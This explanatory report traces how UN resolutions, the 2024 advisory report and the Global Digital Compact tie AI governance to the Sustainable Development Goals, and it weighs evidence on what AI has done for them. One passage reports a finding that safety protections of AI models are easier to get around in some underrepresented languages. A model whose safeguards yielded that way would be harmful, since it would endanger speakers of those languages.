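# AI governance and the Sustainable Development Goals at the United Nations

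## What are the Sustainable Development Goals, and did setting goals work?

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs, or the Goals) are 17 aims, from ending extreme poverty to protecting the oceans, that the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 and want to reach by 2030. They are the UN's main programme for economic, social and environmental development, and since 2024 they have also been part of its plans for artificial intelligence. In September of that year, an expert group advising the Secretary-General published the report "Governing AI for Humanity", and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Both the experts and the governments presented AI as a way to speed up progress on the Goals. How much AI can help depends partly on the technology and partly on what kind of commitment the Goals are and whether earlier goals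 of the same kind changed anything.

### How the UN governs by goals

The UN cannot order a government to build clinics or lay water pipes. Its members can agree on an outcome, set a date for it and publish figures every year, in the hope that comparison and embarrassment will push governments to act. Governments first negotiate a broad goal and split it into targets, many of them with a number or a deadline. Statisticians then attach indicators, which are the quantities to be measured. Countries report on themselves, UN agencies add up the results, and diplomats discuss them, but there is no penalty for a government that misses its targets.

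The UN first set goals for the whole of development with the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). In September 2000, 147 presidents, prime ministers and monarchs met at the UN, adopted the Millennium Declaration and committed themselves to objectives for 2015, according to Clemens, Moss and Kenny's *The Millennium Development Goals, Aid Targets, And The Costs Of Over-Expectations*. The eight resulting goals were to end extreme poverty and hunger, get every child through primary school, promote gender equality, cut child deaths, improve the health of mothers, fight HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases, protect the environment, and build a "global partnership" on matters such as aid and debt.

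Little of this was new in 2000. *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Friedman, 2013) traces many of the targets and indicators to conferences in the 1990s. At the 1990 World Summit for Children, for instance, leaders set ten-year goals for children's health, nutrition and schooling.

The SDGs replaced the MDGs on a much larger scale. The UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015), resolution 70/1, usually called the 2030 Agenda, sets out 17 goals and 169 targets. Member states adopted it without a vote on 25 September 2015. The MDGs were aimed at developing countries, while the SDGs apply to every country and add subjects such as inequality, energy, cities, climate, oceans and justice. A working group of member states drafted the goals during more than two years of public consultation.

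The wider reach came with looser obligations. Paragraph 55 of the resolution defines the targets as "aspirational and global" and lets each government set its own national targets "taking into account national circumstances". A country can therefore meet its own target even if the world misses the global one.

The high-level political forum, a yearly UN meeting on sustainable development, reviews progress on the goals. The Secretary-General supplies a global progress report. For the July 2026 session, this was the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), with inputs from more than 50 international and regional organisations. Governments can also choose to write and present a review of their own record, and 176 countries had done so by the early 2020s. The forum has been useful for sharing experience but has not steered anyone's actions, which is unsurprising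 given its vague mandate, few resources and members who want different things.

### One target, followed down to its indicator

Target 9.c shows how much of a promise can be left out of the number used to measure it. Under Goal 9, on infrastructure, industry and innovation, governments promised to significantly increase access to information and communications technology. They also promised to strive for universal and affordable internet access by 2020 in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies.

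The target has a single indicator, 9.c.1. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, collects the data and sets out the method in the ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025):

share covered = (inhabitants living within range of a mobile signal ÷ total population) × 100

The ITU publishes separate coverage figures for 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G. Mobile operators give the numbers to their national regulator or ministry, which passes them on to the ITU. A person counts as covered if she lives within range of a signal, whether or not she has a subscription or has ever used a phone.

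Coverage therefore doesn't measure whether access is affordable, or whether people have handsets, electricity or the ability to read what is on the screen. By 2025, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 96 per cent of the world's people lived within reach of a 3G signal and 74 per cent were online. At least 22 per cent, or about 1.8 billion people, had a signal but did not use the internet. The ITU itself calls coverage a "minimum indicator" of access, and internet use is measured separately under target 17.8, so the gap is visible to anyone who compares the two. The poorest countries fell short even on coverage, the easier measure. In 2025, five years after the deadline, 12 per cent of people in the least developed countries still had no mobile broadband signal.

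None of the 169 targets mentions AI. The closest are 9.c and a handful on research, technology transfer and internet use. In the 2015 declaration, governments wrote that information and communications technology had "great potential to accelerate human progress", and they wrote roughly the same about AI nine years later. The MDGs had a vaguer version of target 9.c. Under the eighth goal, governments undertook to work with companies to spread the benefits of new technologies, especially in information and communications, but this target had no figure or deadline of its own. Target 9.c improved on it by naming a group of countries and a year.

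### Did the Millennium Development Goals change outcomes?

Child deaths and AIDS deaths fell steeply during the years of the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). It is hard to establish whether the goals contributed, because they applied to every developing country from the same moment, so there is no comparison group without them.

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, asked the narrower question of whether progress sped up. They projected each country's rate of progress before the MDGs forward to 2015 and compared the projection with the actual figures. For child and maternal deaths, they did this twice, using the trends from 1990–2000 and 1996–2001. They also counted how many countries had sped up and tested whether the average rate had changed by more than chance would explain.

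Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, which updates a 2017 version, estimates that faster progress saved 20.9 to 30.3 million more lives than the old trends would have. Of these, 9.7 to 18.7 million were children, 400,000 to 657,000 were mothers, 7.7 million were people who would have died of HIV/AIDS and about 3.2 million of tuberculosis. About two thirds of the lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa, and in the 2017 version only about a fifth were in China and India. This answers one standard objection, that the global averages merely reflect growth in those two countries.

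Other results were weaker. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than would have if the earlier trend had continued. Extreme poverty also fell faster, though in 2017 only 36 countries had enough data for a comparison. The pace of progress on hunger, water and sanitation did not change consistently, and the environmental indicators did not improve systematically.

McArthur and Rasmussen say that they did not test for causation and that it is unclear how one would define the MDGs as a variable. McArthur discloses that he managed the UN Millennium Project, the advisory body that drew up an action plan for the goals.

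Friedman tested when progress on the MDG indicators changed pace, and his results were much less favorable to the goals. He fitted a statistical model to yearly country data to estimate the year, between 1992 and 2008, in which each trend broke. About half of the indicators showed no break. Progress sped up before 2001 on about a third, including deaths of children under five, and a declaration signed in September 2000 cannot have caused an acceleration that was already under way. Only one indicator, the burden of debt payments, showed faster progress starting in 2001 or later in all four versions of the analysis.

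These two findings conflict less than they seem to. McArthur and Rasmussen's range for children's lives saved nearly halves when the baseline moves from the whole of the 1990s to 1996–2001, as one would expect if progress had begun to speed up late in that decade. Most likely, progress began to accelerate before the MDGs, and the acceleration continued or grew under them. Friedman allows that the MDGs may have sustained earlier gains, or helped some regions such as sub-Saharan Africa, without a visible break in the trend across all developing countries.

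An early change in pace also does not count against goal-setting in general, because the UN had already set goals for children in 1990. Friedman found that nearly all of the comparison indicators, which were never in the MDGs, did not change pace in either direction, so something was different about the subjects the UN was campaigning on. The campaigns may explain the difference, but medicine may too. Combination drug therapy, which was not developed because of any declaration, became the standard treatment for HIV in 1997.

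Setting a goal does not seem to be enough on its own. The MDGs covered both sanitation and child survival, with the same deadline and the same signatories, but progress sped up on child survival and mostly did not on sanitation. McArthur and Rasmussen point out that global health gained large new public institutions, private philanthropy, active research and a great deal of public money in those years, and they ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for hunger and sanitation. The link between this support and faster progress is a correlation across a handful of subjects, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

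Research on the SDGs up to 2021 dealt largely with politics and found modest effects. The Goals changed how governments and companies talk. Some governments set up coordinating offices, some cities went further than their national governments, and campaigners in several countries used the Goals to hold officials to their promises. Hardly any government moved substantial money because of the Goals, and many chose the ones that suited their existing plans. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the SDGs existed, and officials never merged the two.

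### What a list leaves out

Even when numerical goals work, they may draw limited money and attention away from whatever is not on the list. Friedman records that critics raised this objection to the MDGs from the beginning. The goals left out equality and agriculture, and critics feared that counting school enrolment would reward governments for filling classrooms regardless of what the children learned.

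Later figures on schooling are consistent with that fear but don't prove it. By 2024, 88 per cent of children worldwide completed primary school. Yet the United Nations reports that across 57 countries with data, the share of pupils who reached minimum proficiency in reading fell from 59 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2022. However, that period includes school closures during the pandemic, and reading also got worse in high-income countries, where the MDGs are very unlikely to be the cause.

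Defenders of the goals reply that a short list raises new money. Donors had cut development aid in the late 1990s, but funding rose after the MDGs. Friedman cites population programmes, which received nearly five times as much from donors in 2009 as in 1999. If total funding grows that fast, subjects left off the list may lose nothing in absolute terms. But the figure covers only one field and doesn't show where the money came from. Both sides could well be right, because critics object to the same narrow focus that helps a goal raise money.

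Governments responded in 2015 with a longer list of goals. Inequality got its own goal, the hunger goal now includes sustainable agriculture, and the education goal now includes learning. The drawback was a framework with more than 230 indicators, nearly 40 per cent of which had no agreed method of measurement at the outset, though all of them have one now. But a government facing 169 targets will choose among them, so some will still be crowded out, and each government will decide which ones.

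AI was on neither list, so anyone who wants UN attention for it before 2030 has a reason to present it as a way to achieve something that is listed, such as better harvests or earlier diagnosis. Dangers that no target covers are harder to raise this way.

### Where the Goals stand, and what follows 2030

Of the 169 targets, 139 have enough data for the UN to judge a trend. Its July 2026 assessment put 15 per cent of those on track or already met, 21 per cent at moderate progress, 32 per cent at marginal progress and 17 per cent at a standstill. The remaining 15 per cent had fallen below their 2015 level. The 15 per cent on track or met is a better guide to the outcome in 2030 than the 36 per cent UN officials often quote, which includes the targets making moderate progress. The UN's own chart key marks those targets as needing acceleration. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN),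 a UN-backed research network, projects nearly the same share, 16 per cent, in a release carried in WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

There have been real gains that the averages don't show. Electricity reaches 92 per cent of people, and 134 countries have met the target on child mortality. But 10 per cent of the world's people still live in extreme poverty, down three percentage points since 2015, and the UN expects the figure to be about 9 per cent in 2030, when the target is zero. Maternal deaths would have to fall by 14.8 per cent a year from 2024 to meet their target, far faster than they ever have.

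Some of these verdicts can change with new estimates. In the advance copy of the Secretary-General's report, the United Nations put hunger at 8.2 per cent in 2024, up from 7.7 per cent in 2015. Weeks later, it published an estimate of 7.8 per cent for 2025 and revised the 2015 figure to 8.0 per cent, so hunger was now slightly lower than when the Goals began.

Extreme poverty has fallen much more slowly since 2015 than it did between 1990 and 2015, but this doesn't prove that the SDGs failed, because the pandemic, debt and war are far more plausible causes of the slowdown. Crediting the MDGs with the earlier progress calls for the same caution. Official development aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the UN puts the yearly financing gap for the Goals in developing countries at about $4 trillion.

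Governments have not settled what comes after 2030. Formal UN talks are due to begin in 2027, when a new Secretary-General takes office, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). UN statisticians have advised weighing political ambition against what countries can measure and pay for. SDSN reports that most member states still support the framework, but a few have turned against it, most notably the United States, which now actively opposes both the idea of sustainable development and the institutions behind it.

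## How do the UN's 2024 texts tie AI governance to the Goals?

In early 2024, the United States, which now opposes the Goals, persuaded other governments to build the General Assembly's first resolution on AI around them. Its text became resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). When the American delegate introduced it on 21 March, she called AI "an engine for us all to make up lost ground" on the Goals, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China followed on 1 July with resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly adopted both without a vote. "Governing AI for Humanity" and the Compact came out that September.

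### Two resolutions from two rivals

In resolution 78/265, governments resolved to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda. They also resolved to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that have the skills, computing power and data to use AI and those that lack them. They encouraged one another to test systems for risks before release, to let users and outsiders report faults, and to label AI-generated content where feasible. In the firmest passage, they called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

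The link to the Goals extends beyond the title to the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy", which includes being "sustainable development oriented" as well as reliable, explainable and protective of privacy. Read literally, the definition excludes a system that meets every other criterion but does nothing for development. The list of dangers begins with risks that could hinder progress on the Goals and ends with accidents and "threats from malicious actors".

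Munoz Tellez (2024), in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that governments had recognised some of the risks but "not sufficiently", and said the risks of systems able to take control were difficult even to conceive. The paper's publisher, the South Centre, is a think tank that developing countries set up to represent their interests, so rich countries were evidently not the only ones who wanted more attention to the risks.

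China's resolution is narrower and deals with capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment they need to use and govern AI. Governments encouraged developed countries, and developing countries with the means, to offer training, technical assistance and joint research laboratories. They also encouraged every country to include AI in its national development plans, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles facing developing countries. In a later paragraph they asked for action against biased algorithms, but they did not name any particular danger in their general warning about malicious or careless use.

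The United States and China could support each other's resolutions largely because doing so required very little of them. Neither resolution is binding, both leave out military uses, and both provide for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". Each country also gained wide backing for its own text. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American text, and over 140 sponsored the Chinese one. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI.

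The United States and China agreed on less than their shared wording suggests. Both resolutions contain the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". On the day the Assembly adopted China's resolution, Fu criticised a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, and said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had included the phrase in its own resolution three months earlier, presumably without thinking that it ruled out such restrictions.

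### What the experts proposed

The 39 experts on the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence served in a personal capacity and did not have to negotiate on behalf of governments. They describe their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), as a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full.

"Governing AI for Humanity", the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, bases its proposals on five guiding principles. The first four call for governance that includes everyone, serves the public interest, develops in step with data governance, and rests on wide cooperation. Only the fifth mentions the Goals, as an example of an international commitment. It would anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, international human rights law and "other agreed international commitments, such as the SDGs".

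The Goals matter more elsewhere in the report, partly through the idea of "missed uses", the experts' term for benefits that are lost because people do not trust AI or because a country lacks the skills, equipment or effective regulation to use it. The next paragraph of their summary begins "AI also brings other risks", so they count a missed use as a risk. There is a good argument for doing so, since an undetected tumour does the same damage whether the software made a mistake or the clinic had no software. But the idea complicates safety policy, because every rule that delays a system then counts as causing harm as well as preventing it. The size of that harm depends on how much good the system would have done, which is often guesswork.

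In paragraph 11, the experts trace a progression from the MDGs through the SDGs to AI. This connection has some basis, since governments had promised to spread new technologies under the eighth MDG and internet access under SDG 9. But those promises were about getting a technology to more people, and they offer little guidance on how to control one. The experts themselves write that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will develop.

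Their best-known finding is that, of the seven AI initiatives they examined from outside the UN, seven countries were party to all and 118 were party to none. The initiatives were the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, the group drafting a Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety. The 118 countries included 48 of Africa's 54 and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

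The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. Only G7 members can join a G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven. The experts also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two Assembly resolutions, which have far wider membership. The count still supports the narrower claim that most governments had no part in the two summits that focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Those governments form a majority at the UN, and many of them have more pressing reasons to discuss health care and farming.

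The table sorts the experts' seven recommendations by purpose and sets each beside what governments wrote into the Compact. The sorting is a matter of judgement, although the experts grouped the fourth, fifth and sixth under the heading "common benefits".

| Recommendation | Mainly serves | Counterpart in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Both the Goals and risk | A panel, with the details left to later talks |
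| 2. Policy dialogue on AI governance | Both | A dialogue, with the details left to later talks |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Risk | An appeal to standards bodies to work together |
| 4. Capacity development network | The Goals | Partnerships and the use of existing UN mechanisms |
| 5. Global fund for AI | The Goals | A request for voluntary financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | The Goals | A working group on data governance in general |
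| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Both, through coordination | A request for a proposal on a wider digital office |

The standards exchange belongs under risk because it would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. Standards bodies have not agreed on how to define even "safety" or "fairness". None of the seven recommendations deals only with severe AI risks, meaning loss of human control over AI and misuse that could cause mass harm. The experts also did not go as far as proposing an international AI agency.

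The first two recommendations include specific work on risk. The panel would publish special reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks", as well as a yearly survey and quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Goals. The dialogue would meet twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments could also use it to tell one another about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

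### How governments wrote the Compact

Governments had been negotiating the Compact for months before the experts finished. The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June 2024, already provided for both a scientific panel and a dialogue.

The final text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, covers digital technology as a whole. The first of its five objectives is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Goals, and the last concerns AI. Principle 8(b) makes the Compact "development-oriented and rooted in the 2030 Agenda". Principle 8(i), the closest to a principle on safety, also begins with development: safe, secure and trustworthy technologies "offer new opportunities to turbocharge development". It then commits governments to a responsible and transparent approach at every stage of a technology's life, "with effective human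 oversight".

Paragraphs 50 to 63 of the Compact deal with AI. Governments began by calling for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach". They then committed to assessing AI's future implications, making national rules compatible, building capacity in developing countries and promoting human oversight. Paragraph 56 covers the Panel and the Dialogue. The last four paragraphs concern skills, data, computing power and money for developing countries. The only specific harms named in these 14 paragraphs are to jobs and the environment. Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse do not appear, though governments acknowledged "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" near the start of the Compact.

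After nearly every commitment, negotiators listed the numbers of the Goals it is meant to serve. The commitments on human oversight of AI and on capacity-building are labelled "all SDGs", while those on the Panel and the Dialogue are labelled SDG 17, the goal on partnerships, finance and technology. None of the 17 Goals that governments chose in 2015 is about dangerous technology, so SDG 17 was probably the nearest fit for a commitment to study the risks of AI. The labels have little practical effect because they refer to whole Goals rather than to targets or indicators, so no one can use the UN's yearly statistics on the Goals to check whether these commitments were kept.

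Comparing the June draft with the final text shows more clearly what governments fought over. In June, they wanted human oversight of technology "in ways that put sustainable development at the centre". By 11 July, in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the phrase was "advance sustainable development", which the final text kept. This slightly demoted sustainable development from the organising purpose of oversight to one of its aims. Principle 8(b) stayed almost unchanged, so the Compact remained a development text.

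Other edits in the same fortnight mattered more:

- In June, governments undertook to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" for AI. In July, they replaced this with sharing best practices and "promoting common understanding". A separate appeal to standards bodies to uphold safety survived.
- The Panel's task grew from "impact and risk assessments" to assessments of impact, risk and opportunity.
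- A target of basic digital skills for at least 80 per cent of people became "maximum coverage", and a ceiling on the price of broadband for the poorest 40 per cent disappeared.
- A request that the Secretary-General establish a global AI fund became a request for financing options.

The last two edits suggest that governments removed specific obligations of every kind. That is a simpler explanation than development pushing safety out, which a reader could infer from the first two edits alone. Vague promises are easier to agree on, and Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that the talks were difficult enough that close observers feared governments would fail to adopt the Compact at all.

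Negotiators also widened the military exclusion. The June draft limited its paragraph on safe AI, and several passages on cybersecurity, to "the non-military domain". In July, negotiators moved the phrase to paragraph 4, where it limits the whole Compact. They also removed international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, from the list of the Compact's foundations. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that states had clashed over military uses of technology.

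The Compact's limit to the civilian domain excludes autonomous weapons and battlefield systems, and diplomats already discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Most of the severe risks from AI remain within its scope, including a company losing control of a commercial model or a criminal group using one to design a pathogen. Models that companies sell to both hospitals and armies are difficult cases, because the UN bodies can discuss only their civilian uses.

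### What "anchoring" changes

Anchoring AI governance in the Goals has almost no legal effect. The 2030 Agenda and the Compact are not legally binding, so tying one to the other creates no duty. The UN Charter is a treaty that binds every member, and human rights treaties bind the states that have joined them, whether or not anyone mentions AI. A government that ignored the whole Compact would break the law only if it also violated a treaty.

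The political effects are larger. UN negotiators like to reuse language that everyone has already accepted, because reopening it invites a new dispute. The American resolution lists eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The same eleven stages appear in China's resolution and then in principle 8(i) of the Compact, where they replaced a shorter list from June. References to the Goals spread in the same way, and anyone who left them out of a new text would have to explain why.

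Tying AI governance to the Goals also gives developing countries a claim they can press. Once governments have agreed that AI should serve the Goals, a country without computing power can argue that this lack is a failure of AI governance. When the Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The delegate said the bloc's flexibility in the talks did not mean it was giving up its priorities, above all capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

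The Assembly can also create UN bodies and set their mandates. A reference to the Goals has the most practical effect in a mandate, because it can determine what goes on the body's agenda.

### The mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue

In the Compact, states promised to create the two bodies but left their design to later talks, led by Costa Rica and Spain. Those talks produced resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. In June, negotiators had added text explicitly limiting the bodies to non-military matters, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

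The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Panel reviews existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and publishes one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do.

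The paragraph that sets out the Panel's tasks doesn't mention the Goals. The experts' quarterly digests on AI and the Goals have been dropped, along with their special reports on new risks. Instead, the Panel may add thematic briefs to its annual report as it sees fit, so its members will largely decide how much to focus on development and how much on risks.

Governments tied the Global Dialogue much more closely to development. Its discussions are to take place "with a view to enabling artificial intelligence to contribute" to the Goals and to closing digital divides. The resolution then lists seven topics, with safe, secure and trustworthy AI first and human oversight sixth. The wording makes safety a topic within a dialogue whose purpose is development. Governments can still discuss safety for as long as they like, but the experts' meeting devoted mainly to risk has been dropped, and the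 resolution has no provision for reporting AI incidents.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution scheduled the 2026 meeting alongside the AI for Good summit, the ITU's yearly event on uses of AI for the Goals, and the 2027 meeting alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Goals. This arrangement saves money, which matters because the Secretary-General must support both bodies within existing resources. It also means that many of the people already there for the other events work on development.

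Consensus broke down over the scientific panel's membership. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. Of the member states, 117 voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 did not record a position.

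The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She did not include development among them, though it had been the main argument for the American resolution less than two years earlier, under the previous administration. Ukraine's delegate raised a much narrower objection, supporting the Panel but opposing a Russian nominee with alleged links to a state-owned bank.

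Governments that backed the Panel already wanted different things from it. China urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while the European Union and the United Kingdom stressed scientific independence. The British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

The Panel and the Dialogue may not last in their present form. The Assembly will review the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and may decide then whether to continue their terms of reference. Before that, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments and try to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. This could move severe risks or capacity-building up the agenda at about the time governments begin formal talks on what should replace the Goals.

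In September 2026 governments were still deciding how broad the review of the Global Digital Compact would be. Schoemaker (2026) warned in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that this procedural decision, which was getting little attention, could largely determine the UN's role in governing technology before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027.

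## How much has AI advanced the Goals, and who has paid for it?

AI could help to accelerate "nearly 80%" of the Goals, according to the United Nations' introductory web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The UN gives no source beside the figure, but it almost certainly comes from a single academic study. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) concluded that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets, or 79 per cent. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence cited that study for the same figure in 2024, but called it "a 2023 review".

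Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help achieve 79 per cent of the targets, but this was later misstated as 80 per cent of the Goals. The targets they identified fall under all 17 Goals, so the share of Goals would be 100 per cent.

### How the researchers arrived at 134 targets

The researchers looked for published evidence of AI helping or hindering each target. They used expert elicitation, a procedure for turning specialists' judgements into data, and served as the experts themselves. For each Goal, one or more of them searched the literature, a colleague not involved in the search reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. A single published study was enough to record a link, although they had several for nearly every target. Laboratory experiments counted as evidence.

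Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) gave the counts as 128 and 58 in a draft with the same title from the year before. Eight of the ten authors divided the Goals among themselves, according to the draft's list of who covered what. A single author from a mechanics department searched the literature on poverty and a specialist in interaction design reviewed the work, though neither is an obvious authority on the causes of poverty.

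The final arithmetic is simple:

- possibly helped: 134 ÷ 169 = 79 per cent
- possibly hindered: 59 ÷ 169 = 35 per cent

The two counts add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 targets are in both. One of these is target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty. AI can help to locate poor areas from satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications that employers ask for. Depending on the size of the overlap, between 75 and 110 targets have evidence of help and none of harm. The UN could have quoted this figure instead, which is 44 to 65 per cent of all targets.

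A bigger problem is that a target counts the same whether AI could help with it slightly or achieve it completely. Target 14.1, on reducing marine pollution, is on the list because software can identify possible oil spills. That is useful to a coastguard with ships and a legal system that fines polluters, but much less useful to one without them.

Vinuesa and colleagues tried to allow for weak evidence. They gave a weight of 1 to rigorous studies that might apply widely, 0.75 to studies with data but limited reach, 0.5 to anecdotal work and 0.25 to pure theory or speculation, and used the highest weight available for each target. The share of targets helped by AI fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share hindered fell from 35 to 23 per cent. But the weights reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a rigorous study of a tiny improvement can still get a weight of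 1.

They also acknowledged limits in their sources. They expected self-interest to push AI researchers and companies towards publishing positive results. A significant fraction of the favourable studies took place in laboratories or used prototypes. They found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research. These limits could make the count too generous in some places, and it could be too low in others because the search predates today's chatbots.

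Researchers still rely on the study by Vinuesa and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (September 2026) cites it for AI's connection with the Goals and adds a conceptual map drawn from existing literature. The map places the environmental goals close to AI, and poverty, hunger, gender equality and inequality further away. This is more informative than a yes or no for each target, but it is still not a measurement.

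### What experts expected in 2024

The Advisory Body had better evidence of its own. In August 2024, UN staff asked 121 experts from 38 countries what AI was doing for the Goals and what it would do over the next three years. The staff had invited more than 1,000 people, largely from the UN's own technology networks, and asked only about positive effects. Relying on those networks and leaving out negative effects should both have made the answers more optimistic.

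Respondents rated effects from 1 to 5, where 1 means no positive effect, 2 minor, 3 positive, 4 major and 5 transformative. "Poorer" in the table means low- and lower-middle-income countries. Only respondents who said they knew such countries answered questions about them, and between 40 and 67 did so on each subject for the three-year forecast.

| Area | Poorer countries, so far | Poorer countries, next three years | Richer countries, next three years |
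|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 2.17 | 2.40 | 2.96 |
| Health | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.75 |
| Education | 2.09 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| Hunger | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Poverty | 1.56 | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| Inequality | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.53 |

The average expert expected AI to have between no effect and a minor effect on poverty and inequality in poorer countries. The forecasts for health and hunger were slightly below the scores for AI's effect so far. The experts evidently didn't expect an acceleration, but the lower forecasts don't mean they expected a decline, because the two questions were worded differently.

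In response to a separate question, 21 per cent of respondents said AI would probably have a major positive effect on the Goals in poorer countries within three years, compared with 46 per cent for richer countries. About four in ten thought such an effect was at least ten years away in poorer countries, well past the 2030 deadline.

These were guesses, and AI has become far more capable since August 2024, so a new survey might well produce higher scores. However, the barriers respondents rated most serious were poor infrastructure, lack of computing power and too few people trained to build models, and better models do not provide missing infrastructure such as power lines.

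### What has AI measurably done?

In November 2026, the UN's Scientific Panel found that AI designed for specific jobs in health and agriculture had already brought documented benefits in actual use, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Panel also found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can get around its safety protections more easily in some of them. A tool that did well in an English-language trial may therefore do less good and more harm among people who don't speak English.

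SDGCounting and Kickert (2026), in *AI at UNGA*, collected examples from the meetings around that September's General Assembly. The most striking comes from Togo, where satellite images and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) helped direct cash payments during the Covid pandemic. They report that this made the process about 42 per cent more effective, but don't say how effectiveness was measured or what the process was compared with.

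If "effective" means benefit to poor people per dollar, the Togo result is the best argument for AI as an accelerator. A programme that does 42 per cent more good with each dollar could lose about 30 per cent of its budget (1 − 1 ÷ 1.42), a larger cut than the fall in official aid in 2025, and still do as much good as before. But this gain would apply only to programmes that hand out money and have trouble identifying the right recipients, and those programmes would still need funding.

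Margaret Odera, a community health worker in Nairobi, said that technical upgrades had helped Kenya's electronic health system find 30,000 people who did not know they had diabetes. It is unclear how much of this was due to AI, how many of these people a clinic would have found anyway, and how many then received treatment. Odera also asked whether AI would ever be able to translate Luhya, the language her grandmother speaks.

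Some reported successes are national strategies, which are even further removed from anyone's health or income because a plan may or may not lead to anything. In a 2025 paper on financing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited a German training course for officials and reported that over 87 per cent of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months".

None of these figures measures how far AI has moved an SDG indicator. That would require comparing an outcome, such as deaths or test scores, between people who had the tool and similar people who did not, and then counting how many people the tool reached. This should be easier than judging the MDGs, because a ministry can introduce a diagnostic tool in half its districts and wait a year before extending it to the rest. Until more ministries do this, it is fair to claim "documented benefits in some tasks" but not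 "accelerating 80 per cent of the Goals".

### The charge of techno-optimism

In the Compact's first published draft, governments promised to develop open-source software and shared digital systems as a way to reach the Goals. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, objected in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) that the text "risks leaning too heavily on techno-optimism", given the other structural barriers to the Goals. The objection was about digital infrastructure in general, but it easily applies to AI too.

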